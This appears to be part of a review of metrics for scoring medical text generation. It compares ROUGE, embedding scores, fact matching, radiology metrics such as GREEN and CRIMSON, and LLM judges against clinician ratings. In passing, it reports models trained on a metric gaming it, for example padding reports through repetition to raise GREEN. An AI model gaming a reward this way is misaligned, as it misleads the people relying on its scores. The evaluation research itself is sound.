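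Two annotators with biomedical training compared 597 summaries with the references. They rated fluency and checked whether the patients, treatment and outcome matched, whether the summary gave the same direction of effect (the treatment helps, harms or makes no difference), and how strongly it made the claim. Five raters then compared pairs of summaries and chose the one that reflected the reference's content more accurately.

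On single summaries, ROUGE's correlations with the four measures were all between −0.04 and 0.01. BERTScore's were between −0.04 and 0.04. The systems' ranks did not agree either:

| System | ROUGE | BERTScore | Patients, treatment and outcome | Direction of effect | Raters' choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
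| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| BART (baseline) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The system with the best ROUGE score was the worst at getting the direction of effect right. Across the six systems, the ROUGE ranking had a Spearman correlation of −0.66 with the ranking for matching patients, treatment and outcome, −0.26 with the ranking for direction of effect, and 0.03 with the ranking from the raters' choices. Six systems are too few to prove that ROUGE ranks systems in reverse order. The raters' ranking is also uncertain, because when their choices were randomly resampled, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original.

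One cause seems to be stock phrases that the systems learned from their training summaries, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use". Some seven-word phrases appeared in up to 70% of a system's outputs. Phrases like these match the references' style, but they also state a conclusion, which will often be wrong if a system repeats them regardless of the evidence.

*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) found only weak correlations between human ratings and several newer metrics designed to detect factual errors. GPT-4's grades correlated more strongly with the human ratings, at 0.63 for coverage and 0.55 for factual accuracy.

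### Notes by newer models

Handoff notes, which emergency physicians write when a patient moves to a ward, provide a clear case of disagreement. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write them at a New York hospital. Three emergency physicians rated the model's notes and the original physicians' notes for 50 patients on scales from 1 to 5:

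| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore (precision) | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's handoff notes scored higher than the physicians' on the similarity metrics, but physician raters gave higher ratings to the physicians' notes. Much of this disagreement comes from the reference notes. The hospital's handoff notes varied in quality, so the team spent 200 hours improving them and used the improved notes for both training and testing. The model therefore learned the references' style, whereas the physicians had written their notes before that style existed. About 9.6% of the model's notes contained incorrect information, compared with 2.0% of the physicians'.

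*TN-Eval* (2025), a study of notes on behavioural therapy sessions, found that all the word-overlap metrics gave similar values throughout, so they could not separate good notes from bad ones. Human raters and language-model graders agreed that the human-written notes were about 10% less complete and 10% less concise than the models' notes. On faithfulness, however, the human raters preferred the human-written notes, while the language-model graders preferred the models' notes.

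In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), clinicians and models made treatment decisions from summaries written by a language model. They were slightly more likely to recommend that patients manage the problem themselves, and less likely to recommend a visit, when the summary scored higher on standard metrics. The paper suggests that high-scoring summaries may play down important details. However, mild cases may simply be easier to summarise, which would produce the same weak correlations without any fault in the summaries.

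*ASCRIBE*, the 2026 study of Thai clinical notes, compared two frontier models under three prompts: a standard prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the team's own, which told the model to list the facts and rank them by importance before writing the note. The table gives the results for 44 real consultations. ROUGE-L compares each note with the physician's. Completeness is the share of the consultation's facts that the note contains, and grounding is the share of the note's statements that the transcript supports. A language model judged completeness and grounding.

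| Model and prompt | ROUGE-L | Completeness | Grounding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, standard | 0.339 | 51.6 | 86.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, step by step | 0.321 | 52.0 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ASCRIBE | 0.317 | 58.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 0.302 | 55.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-5.4, step by step | 0.281 | 58.6 | 93.3 |
| GPT-5.4, ASCRIBE | 0.278 | 62.6 | 98.3 |

ROUGE-L ranks the six set-ups in almost the opposite order to the judge. Its Spearman correlation is −0.94 with both completeness and grounding. A developer who relied on ROUGE-L would choose Gemini with the standard prompt, which has the lowest completeness of the six.

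The team also trained a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, to maximise its ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L rose from 0.300 to 0.315, but completeness fell from 42.5 to 35.7. When the team trained the same model to maximise the judge's measures instead, completeness rose to 63.7 and ROUGE-L fell to 0.205. This second result is partly circular, because the judge's measures were both the training goal and the test.

The judge may also score long notes too highly, because it checked completeness against a list of facts that another model had extracted from the transcript, and physicians deliberately leave some facts out. A physician who prefers short notes might agree with ROUGE-L more often than the judge did. The team checked its judges against only one physician.

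Similarity metrics and language-model judges agreed better in *When Reasoning Hurts*, the 2026 comparison of GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-E4B on 326 consultations. Each model wrote notes with and without its reasoning mode, and with and without an example note from the same dataset. GPT-5.4 without reasoning ranked first on the average of seven similarity metrics and with both language-model judges. It scored much lower on all three measures when it used reasoning.

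Much of this agreement comes from the two set-ups that came last on every measure, both of which used GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Across all 12 set-ups, the Spearman correlation between the similarity average and the judge's grades is 0.59 when GPT-5.4 mini is the judge and 0.71 when the judge is Gemma-4-E4B, which was also one of the models under test. Without those two set-ups, the correlations fall to 0.29 and 0.50.

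When the prompt included an example note, which the models were told to use only as a guide to style and organisation, the similarity average rose in all six comparisons. Gemma-4-E4B's grades rose in five of the six, but GPT-5.4 mini's fell in five of the six, by at most 0.04 points on a 5-point scale. The examples may have made the notes look more like the references without making them noticeably better. No clinician graded the notes. Both judges could see the reference, so their grades may also partly reflect resemblance to it.

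## Embedding scores and matching of medical facts

Researchers developed embedding scores to give credit for synonyms, which most overlap scores miss. Embedding scores compare numerical representations of words or sentences, in which terms with similar meanings should lie close together. Fact matching instead extracts medical content, such as diagnoses and findings, from both texts and compares the two lists. Most of the evidence on fact matching comes from radiology, where radiologists have counted the errors in hundreds of reports.

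### BERTScore

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, uses a language model such as Google's BERT to turn each word or part of a word into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. The vector depends on the surrounding text, so "cold" has a different vector in "cold hands" than in "caught a cold".

The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors x and y:

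cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| × |y|)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The program then works as follows:

1. It computes a vector for every word in the candidate and the reference.
2. For each candidate word, it finds the reference word with the most similar vector and records the similarity.
3. The average of these similarities is the precision.
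4. It repeats the search from the reference words to the candidate, and the average is the recall.
5. It combines precision and recall into F1 with the usual formula.

If BERTScore assigned a similarity of 1 to identical words and 0 to all others, its result would be nearly the same as ROUGE-1's. Its advantage is the partial credit for words that are related but not identical.

Wrong answers also get that credit. In the *Cryptosporidium* example, suppose that identical words have a similarity of 1, unrelated words 0.5, and each word of the two organisms' names 0.6. The wrong sentence then scores (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.6)/8, or 0.90. The correct short answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of (2 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/8, or 0.63, so its F1 is 0.77. The gap is smaller than on ROUGE-1 (0.75 against 0.40). In this simplified model, the wrong answer always scores higher if the two parasites' names are at least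 as similar as unrelated words, which they should be, since both appear in sentences about diarrhoea and stool tests.

### BLEURT and sentence similarity

BLEURT, which Google researchers published in 2020, feeds both texts together into a BERT model. The model returns one number that estimates how a person would rate the candidate against the reference. Its developers trained it first on millions of artificially altered sentences from Wikipedia, then on human ratings of machine translations. A model trained this way can learn that a missing "not" is serious if the raters marked such errors down. But translations of news articles contain few drug doses, so the model learns little about those from the ratings.

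To compute sentence cosine similarity, a model turns each text into a single vector, and the score is the cosine between the two vectors. Scoring is fast because a program can store the vector of each reference and reuse it. But the vector has the same number of entries whether the text is a drug name or a paragraph, so a single "no" in a long answer may change it very little.

### Synonyms, negation and numbers

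Embedding scores reduce the penalty for paraphrase. In the spine-report test by Palau and colleagues, rewording lowered BERTScore less than half as much as it lowered BLEU, and on medical questions BERTScore generally agreed with clinicians better than ROUGE did.

Negation is harder for embedding scores to detect. In the same spine test, reversing a negation apparently lowered BERTScore exactly as much as harmless rewording did. One cause is that BERT learns by predicting missing words from their context. "Hypertension" and "hypotension", or "left" and "right", appear in nearly the same contexts, so their vectors tend to be similar. The same problem affects numbers, because "5 mg" and "50 mg" can fill the same gap in a sentence.

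BERTScores also tend to bunch near the top of the scale, because even unrelated words have a similarity well above 0. In the rare-disease study, for example, the models averaged 0.84 to 0.88. BERTScore's developers offer a rescaled version, (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of randomly paired sentences. If b is 0.80, then 0.84 becomes 0.20 and 0.88 becomes 0.40. Rescaling makes the differences easier to read but does not change how the answers rank. *RadEval* notes that BERTScore also varies with the language model and the layer that supplies the vectors, so scores from different papers can be compared only if these settings match.

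A general language model may not represent rare diseases or drug names well, so some researchers use models trained on medical text. The gains have been small so far. In Croxford's study of generated diagnoses, the best medical model was not significantly better than ROUGE-L.

### Matching diagnoses and findings

To match facts, a program typically extracts the medical terms from both texts, maps each term to an entry in a medical vocabulary, and compares the two sets of entries, usually by F1. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a common choice of vocabulary. It links many vocabularies, including SNOMED CT, and gives each concept its own code, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" both become C0027051. MEDCON, a metric for clinical notes, compares UMLS concepts in this way.

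Comparing sets of concepts handles synonyms only if the program recognises both terms, and in HIVMedQA adding synonyms helped only a little. It can also give a wrong answer a perfect score. For example, the reference "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion" and the candidate "Small left pneumothorax. No pleural effusion" both contain the concepts pneumothorax, pleural effusion, small and left, so the F1 is 1 although the candidate gets both findings wrong. To avoid this, a matcher has to record whether each finding is present or absent and which words describe it.

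Extraction errors lower the scores of correct answers. Suppose the program finds 90% of the facts in any text and misses the others at random. If the reference and a perfect paraphrase contain the same 100 facts, the program finds 90 in each but only about 81 in both, so the F1 is 0.90. A word-for-word copy would score 1, because the program would miss the same facts in both texts. The method therefore still penalizes paraphrase somewhat, even though it does not compare words directly.

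### Splitting a text into claims

Language models can extract facts without a fixed vocabulary by rewriting a text as a list of short claims. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *DOCLENS*, used GPT-4 to split both the reference and the candidate in this way. Another model then decided whether one text supported each claim from the other. The scores are:

- **Claim recall:** the share of the reference's claims that the candidate supports
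- **Claim precision:** the share of the candidate's claims that the reference supports

DocLens also scores citations. If a generated note cites lines of the doctor-patient conversation, a model checks whether those lines support each statement. This check needs no reference note, so it can catch an invented symptom even if the clinician's note is incomplete.

In the *Cryptosporidium* example, the reference contains one claim. The wrong sentence does not support that claim, so the sentence scores 0 on both recall and precision. The short answer should score 1 on both, but a strict checker might reject it because, without the question, the organism's name does not state that it caused anything.

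The model that checks the claims also makes mistakes. On MedNLI, a medical test of whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 was right about 92% of the time, while TRUE, an older specialised model, was right 82% of the time. At 92% accuracy, a checker would make between one and two wrong decisions on average in a note with 20 claims. To compare DocLens with older metrics, Xie and colleagues chose pairs of outputs on which two metrics disagreed and asked medical experts which output they preferred. DocLens agreed with the experts substantially more often. This comparison shows which metric better matches expert preference when the two disagree, but it leaves out the cases where they agree.

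Advice to patients is harder to split into separate facts than a clinical note. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, found several ways FActScore, an earlier method designed for biographies, fails on medical answers. One answer said that if the tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist. FActScore turned this into "The tests are rare", which the answer never stated, and "They may recommend that you see a specialist", which omits the condition. It also extracted "I spoke to your doctor", which no medical source can confirm.

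MedScore splits answers into claims using instructions and examples written for medical answers, and it extracts up to three times as many valid claims as earlier methods. A model then checks each claim against its own knowledge, a doctor's answer or passages from medical literature. The score is the share of claims that the model judges true, and it varied significantly with the splitting method, the source used for checking and the model.

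The verdict can depend as much on the source as on the claim. One claim stated that most surgeons recommend four to eight weeks off from physically demanding jobs after wrist cyst removal. The model marked it false because a retrieved article on military patients gave no such recommendation. The claim may well be true, but MedScore has only two verdicts, so a lack of evidence counts as an error.

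Both methods give every claim the same weight. An answer with nine true claims and one tenfold overdose would score 0.9 on MedScore.

### Labels and graphs for radiology reports

Radiology researchers started matching facts early because X-ray reports mention a fairly small set of findings. CheXbert, a language model trained for the purpose, labels a report for 14 categories such as pneumothorax and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). A program can then compare the labels of the two reports, or the model's internal vectors for them. In *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026) audited 13 studies of medical image models. Six used labels of this kind, four used BLEU or ROUGE and one used BERTScore, though several of the models do not write reports. Labels cannot show errors about a finding's size or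 side, or about findings outside the 14 categories.

RadGraph F1 compares two reports by converting them into graphs. The RadGraph model turns each report into a graph whose nodes are anatomical terms and observations, with each observation labelled present, absent or uncertain. The edges are relations, such as "located at" or "modifies". The review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* gives the calculation. A node matches if its text and label are the same in both graphs, and an edge matches if its two ends and its type are the same. RadGraph F1 is the average of the F1 for nodes and the F1 for edges.

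Here are three candidates for the reference "small left effusion", assuming that the graph has three nodes ("small", "left" and "effusion") and two edges:

| Candidate | Verdict | ROUGE-1 | RadGraph F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tiny left effusion | harmless change | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| small right effusion | wrong side | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| no left effusion | finding reversed | 0.67 | 0.20 |

Unlike ROUGE-1, RadGraph F1 separates the reversed finding from the other two. But it penalizes the wrong side of the chest and a near-synonym for "small" equally, because each changes one node and one edge. *RadEval* points out that the score also depends on the accuracy of the program that builds the graph.

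### Radiologists' error counts

The standard test of radiology metrics comes from Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*. They took 50 chest X-ray reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, as references. For each one, they searched the collection's training set for the report with the highest BLEU, the highest BERTScore, the highest CheXbert similarity and the highest RadGraph F1, which gave 200 candidates. Six radiologists, who did not know where the candidates came from, counted six types of error in each one:

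- a false finding
- a missing finding
- a wrong location
- a wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference does not mention
- a missing comparison with an earlier scan

They also marked each error as clinically significant or not.

The team then compared the error counts with the metrics. In its first analysis, posted in 2022, Kendall's tau was as follows, with the sign reversed so that higher is better:

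| Metric | All errors | Significant errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.500 | 0.496 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.463 | 0.459 |
| BLEU | 0.459 | 0.445 |
| CheXbert similarity | 0.457 | 0.418 |

A tau of 0.50 means that two rankings put about 75% of pairs in the same order. The differences between the metrics are small for a sample of 200, and no metric agrees better with the significant errors than with all errors.

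The reports that scored highest on BLEU contained 0.81 false findings on average, compared with 0.48 for BERTScore and 0.43 for RadGraph. The reports that scored highest on CheXbert had about twice as many location errors as the BLEU reports (0.23 against 0.11), as expected from labels that ignore location.

BERTScore did not keep its lead on real systems. The team scored five report-writing models and a baseline that gave each patient a random report from the training set. BLEU and RadGraph F1 ranked all five models above this baseline, but BERTScore and CheXbert similarity did not, which is a serious failure for metrics meant to compare models.

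The team therefore combined BLEU and RadGraph F1 into a new metric, RadCliQ, with a linear regression that predicts the number of errors:

predicted errors = 1.642 − 0.559 × BLEU − 0.526 × RadGraph F1

Here both scores are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. RadCliQ reached a tau of 0.522, slightly better than any single metric, but the team had fitted it to the same 200 reports. A later version combines all four metrics, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2026).

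ReXVal has two limitations that affect every metric tested on it. Its candidate reports were written by radiologists and chosen for their resemblance to the reference, so their errors may not represent those a model makes. Radiologists also counted errors without adjusting for report length. *RaTEScore* (2024) gives the example of a one-sentence report and a twenty-sentence report that are rated equally bad because they have the same number of errors.

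### GREEN

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to list the errors in a report. The training data were 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports, with errors that GPT-4 had identified in the same six categories as ReXVal. The model counts significant errors, insignificant errors and matched findings, and the score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

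On ReXVal, the paper reports these values of tau with the radiologists' total error counts:

| Metric | Tau |
| --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.35 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 |
| GREEN score | 0.63 |
| GREEN, plain error count | 0.79 |
| Radiologists | 0.81 |

RadCliQ's figure is probably too high because its training data came from ReXVal. RadGraph F1 has a tau of 0.57 in the paper's table and 0.47 in its text, perhaps because two versions of the metric exist.

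The radiologists' correlation of 0.81 probably involves averages over several radiologists, because the paper gives correlations of only 0.41 to 0.60 between individual radiologists. If so, GREEN's error count ranks reports about as well as a panel does, and better than a single radiologist would.

GREEN's plain error count beats its score by a wide margin when both are compared with radiologists' raw error totals. This test favours the count because the score divides by a quantity that grows with the length of the report. When two radiologists instead chose the better of two reports, the score matched their choice in 62% of cases and the error count in 57%, and the confidence intervals overlap almost completely.

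Dividing by matched findings also lets a report raise its score by adding routine statements. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80. If it adds five correct but routine statements, such as a normal heart size, it scores 0.90 with the same error. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) cites a project that used GREEN as a training reward and produced reports up to 2.5 times as long, mostly through repetition.

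GREEN's instructions, as reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), appear contradictory. The model must count findings missing from the candidate, but must also "Evaluate only the findings that appear in both reports". The paper finds that metrics based on language models still miscount errors such as omissions, though it rates GREEN the most robust existing metric across types of scan.

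GREEN takes about 3.75 seconds per report on one graphics processor, or about one second per report when it processes several reports together, compared with 0.015 seconds for ROUGE. On 15 pairs of abdominal CT reports, which it had not seen in training, its count of significant errors was off by an average of 5.3 per report, where the average number of errors was 9.2. Training on other kinds of scan reduced the average miscount to 3.1.

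Two other metrics give more detail about each error. *FineRadScore* (2024) has a language model correct a report line by line and rate the severity of each correction. It agreed with radiologists about as well as RadCliQ did on 40 held-out ReXVal pairs. *RadReason* (2025) scores each of the six error types separately and reaches a tau of 0.730 on ReXVal.

### Weighting errors by severity

A radiologist cares much more about a missed pneumothorax than about a missed cervical rib. GREEN classifies errors only as significant or insignificant, and a single score does not show which kind of error lowered it. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) therefore argues that a metric should be accurate both at detecting significant errors and at tolerating harmless changes.

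Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, use four levels. GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each one a weight:

- 1 for an urgent finding, such as a tension pneumothorax
- 0.5 for a finding that changes treatment but is not urgent
- 0.25 for a minor finding worth recording
- 0 for a finding that is expected or harmless

The weight of a finding depends on the patient. Calcium in the aorta is expected at age 75 but may need follow-up at age 25. Normal findings do not count, so padding the output with them does not raise the score.

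A finding of weight w that appears in both reports earns w × w/(w + E), where E is 0.5 for each significant mistake in its details, such as the wrong side. If C is the total credit, F the total weight of invented findings and W the total weight of the reference's findings, then:

CRIMSON = (C − F) / W

The metric compresses negative scores so that they never fall below −1. If the reference reports a pneumothorax (weight 1) and a moderate effusion (weight 0.5), a candidate report that misses only the effusion scores 1/1.5 = 0.67, and one that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.5/1.5 = 0.33. GREEN would give both 0.50. A candidate that calls everything normal scores 0, so a positive score means that the candidate is better than a blank template.

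Baharoon and colleagues compared CRIMSON with other metrics on ReXVal's significant errors. They tested each group of 50 candidates separately, according to the metric that had picked them:

| Metric (tau) | CheXbert's picks | BERTScore's picks | RadGraph's picks | BLEU's picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| BERTScore | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| RaTEScore | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
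| RadGraph F1 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| GREEN score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| CRIMSON score | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| GREEN, error count | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| CRIMSON, weighted error count | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

CRIMSON's score does better than GREEN's in two columns and worse in the other two. With 50 reports per column, the confidence intervals extend about 0.15 on each side. The weighted error count does better, but its lead over GREEN's unweighted count is also small.

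ROUGE-L does surprisingly well here. It beats BERTScore in all four columns and RaTEScore, which compares embeddings of medical terms, in three, so a clinical embedding is no clear improvement here either. ROUGE-L probably does well because ReXVal's candidates are reports that radiologists wrote for the same collection. They share a house style, so a difference in wording often means a difference in findings. But when Yang and colleagues rewrote reports with synonyms and antonyms, ROUGE-L did no better than chance.

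The same team built RadJudge, a set of 30 cases in which three chest radiologists agreed on how to rank the candidates. CRIMSON passed all 30; GREEN passed 10; CheXbert, RaTEScore and RadCliQ passed 8 each; BERTScore passed 6; RadGraph F1 passed 5; BLEU passed 4; and ROUGE-L passed 2. BERTScore failed all three cases on paraphrase, which embeddings should handle. However, the test is hard on continuous metrics, because when the radiologists consider two reports equivalent, a metric passes only if its scores for them differ by no more than 0.01. The cases also test the principles on which the team built CRIMSON, such as allowing for the patient's age, so its perfect result is weak evidence of how it would do on cases that someone else had written.

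### Tests beyond ReXVal

RadMatch, a metric by Corbière's team, extracts findings, matches them and grades the differences in separate steps. It keeps normal findings, because "no pulmonary embolism" is the most important sentence in a report on a patient with a suspected embolism. Each finding gets one of four levels of urgency, and the main score is the number of errors above the lowest level. A radiologist can trace every counted error to a pair of findings.

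The team tested it with Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on four sets of reports. RadEvalExpert contains 624 reports by three report-writing models, and RadPref contains 200 candidate reports that Baharoon's team collected. For its own set, MetricEval-BodyCT, the team that ran the test had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 100 CT reports three times each with up to seven errors. Two radiologists read each of the 300 versions.

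| Test set | Errors counted | RadMatch (tau) | Earlier metric (tau) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReXVal | all | 0.79 | CRIMSON, 0.65 |
| RadEvalExpert | significant | 0.52 | best of several, below 0.26 |
| RadPref | significant | 0.63 | RadFact, 0.53 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT | significant | 0.45 | CRIMSON, 0.35 |

RadMatch's lead on ReXVal is partly due to comparing different kinds of scores. Its figure is for an error count, while those for GREEN (0.63) and CRIMSON are for normalised scores. GREEN's own error count also reached 0.79. RadMatch's lead on RadEvalExpert is more impressive, and the low results of the earlier metrics there suggest that ReXVal overstates how well they work on model-written reports.

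On the CT reports, the two radiologists agreed less about significant errors (tau 0.40) than about all errors (tau 0.69). RadMatch's tau of 0.45 for significant errors is therefore about as good as the agreement between the radiologists, but its 0.53 for all errors is clearly worse.

Three radiologists also checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted, but only 75 of the 100 errors it called significant. They could see each decision before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

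Breaking the task into steps, as RadMatch does, did not in itself improve agreement. A single request to the same model for the number of significant errors scored 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, compared with 0.79 and 0.52 for RadMatch. However, the steps also provide a record of which findings were wrong.

A fluent report can be less accurate than a fixed template that calls everything normal, whatever the scan shows. Corbière and colleagues compared 10 chest X-ray models and 13 CT models with such a template. On MIMIC-CXR, the best model averaged 2.08 significant errors per report and the template 2.53. On CT, 38 of 41 combinations of model and dataset did significantly worse than the template, because the models invented more significant findings than they correctly reported. One model, Merlin, reported a hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one set, including 86% of those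 in which the radiologist had described a prostate.

RadMatch treats any finding that the reference does not mention as absent, so some of these unsupported claims may be real findings that the radiologist left out. The team estimated that, on two of the CT sets, even the run closest to the template would need 43% to 69% of its unsupported claims to be harmless or true to match the template.

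## Language models as graders

A large language model can also grade an answer directly when given the question, the answer and marking instructions. Researchers call such a model an LLM judge. In principle, it can accept "Cryptosporidium parvum" and reject the *Giardia* sentence, which no overlap score did. In most direct comparisons, LLM judges agree with clinicians better than similarity scores do. But the best-known medical test of the method is too small to show this advantage, and LLM judges also make systematic errors.

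### What the judge receives

The prompt for clinical notes in MedHELM, a set of medical benchmarks led by Stanford University, is a typical example. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) printed it in full in the preprint. It contains:

1. a role and a task (a medical expert who evaluates a clinical note)
2. the conversation between doctor and patient
3. the model's note
4. the reference note
5. three criteria (accuracy, completeness and clarity), each with a scale from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent")
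6. the output format, which is a score and a short explanation for each criterion

The judge's instructions are to compare the note with the reference "when needed". The judge can therefore accept a good note that differs from the reference, but it must also decide when the reference matters. It writes each score before the explanation, so the explanation cannot influence the score. Some researchers have the judge reason first, but Bedi's team left this step out to save running time.

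In other studies, a judge compares two texts and picks the better one, or checks a single text for a specific fault and returns pass or fail. Some prompts add detailed rules for each score or a few answers that experts have marked. A jury is a group of models that grade the same answer separately, usually with the same prompt, and the study averages their scores.

### The *Cryptosporidium* example

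A capable judge with the question and the reference in its prompt should give the correct short answer 5 for accuracy and the wrong sentence about *Giardia* 1. But the wrong sentence is clear, so it might get 5 for clarity. Its average on MedHELM's three criteria would then be 2.3 out of 5 if it got 1 for completeness, or 3.0 if it got 3 because it does name an organism. A study that reports only the average could therefore give a wrong diagnosis a middling score.

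Something similar happened in HIVMedQA, the source of the example. A model diagnosed dementia caused by HIV when the patient had progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a different brain disease. The judge's average score was 3 out of 5, but it correctly explained that the model had missed the typical pattern on the MRI scan. A clinician can check such an explanation, whereas a ROUGE score of 0.6 comes with none. The safest way to use a judge's scores is to report accuracy separately.

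### MedHELM's jury

The published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), compares nine models on 37 benchmarks, 13 of which require free-text answers. A jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B grades those answers. Each judge marks an answer on three criteria, and the answer's score is the average of the nine marks.

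To test the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 outputs on the same criteria, with at least two clinicians per output. Thirty-one of the outputs were notes from ACI-Bench, a set of doctor-patient conversations, and 25 were answers to patients' questions from a set called MEDIQA. The team standardised each rater's marks, which removes differences in strictness, and calculated the intraclass correlation with the clinicians' average. The last column shows the average agreement between pairs of clinicians, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

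| Outputs | Jury | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Between clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 56 | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) |
| 31 clinical notes | 0.305 (0–0.67) | 0.445 (0–0.73) | 0.250 (0–0.64) | 0.458 (0.20–0.95) |
| 25 patient answers | 0.625 (0.15–0.83) | 0.343 (0–0.71) | 0.668 (0.25–0.85) | 0.520 (0.50–0.53) |

These figures are the same as in the 2025 preprint. The set of benchmarks has since grown from 35 to 37, but the test of the jury has not been expanded.

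The jury ranks first on all outputs combined, but second to ROUGE-L on notes and second to BERTScore on patient answers. The intervals are so wide that any of the three could be the best. Because all three scored the same outputs, there could be a real difference even though the intervals overlap, but the jury's overall lead of 0.03 over BERTScore is very weak evidence of one.

An intraclass correlation of 0.47 also sounds higher than the agreement it describes. The version that the team used gives the reliability of two raters' average. For two sets of standardised marks with an ordinary correlation r, it equals:

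2r / (1 + r)

The jury's 0.47 therefore corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 with the clinicians' average. ROUGE-L's 0.36 corresponds to about 0.22, and BERTScore's 0.44 to about 0.28. Because the marks are standardised, the test also cannot show whether a 4 from the jury means the same as a 4 from a clinician.

The jury probably agreed with clinicians slightly less than another clinician would have, although Bedi and colleagues conclude that it beat the agreement between clinicians, with an intraclass correlation of 0.47 against 0.43. They compared the jury's marks with an average over clinicians, but compared each clinician with a single colleague, whose marks are noisier than an average. Under the measurement error model from the first section, an intraclass correlation of 0.43 means that two clinicians' marks correlate at 0.27. Each clinician's marks would then correlate at about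 0.34 with the average of two other clinicians, which is an intraclass correlation of 0.51.

The published version adds a comparison of individual cases. The jury was substantially closer to the clinicians than the automatic metrics were in 32% to 34% of cases, and the metrics were closer in 27% to 29%. On medium-quality outputs, the jury's correlation with the clinicians was 0.414, compared with 0.386 for ROUGE-L. The paper describes the two methods' strengths as complementary, which fits its data better than its statement that ROUGE-L and BERTScore cannot assess medical accuracy.

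The team also tested seven combinations of judges, presumably every possible combination of the three, including single judges and pairs. These combinations ranked the nine models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.89 over the 13 benchmarks, though only 0.54 on one of them, so the choice among these three judges matters little for the ranking. The study doesn't show whether clinicians would rank the models the same way, since they rated outputs from only two benchmarks.

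### HIVMedQA's judge and four clinicians

Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues used GPT-4o as the only judge of answers to their HIV questions. It received the question, the answer and the reference, and scored five qualities from 0 to 5: comprehension of the question, reasoning, medical knowledge, freedom from demographic bias, and safety. They tried several prompts and kept the one that gave paraphrased reference answers the highest scores. As with their word-overlap metric, this selection method favors leniency, so the tests on poor answers matter more.

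The judge did well on those tests. The weakest model, Llama 3.2 1B, averaged 2.13 for knowledge, compared with 4.43 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 4.93 for the paraphrased references. Llama scored only 0.02 below Claude on the word-overlap metric.

Four clinicians then scored nine answers on four of the five qualities. The average of their marks was fairly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.79. The table compares it with the judge's marks. The kappa here is a weighted version that penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

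| Quality | Spearman correlation | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comprehension | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Reasoning | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Knowledge | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Safety | 0.82 | 0.51 |

For knowledge, the judge's correlation of 0.69 looks much better than the word-overlap metric's 0.235, but with nine answers, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.93. The team also chose answers that ranged from very bad to very good, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

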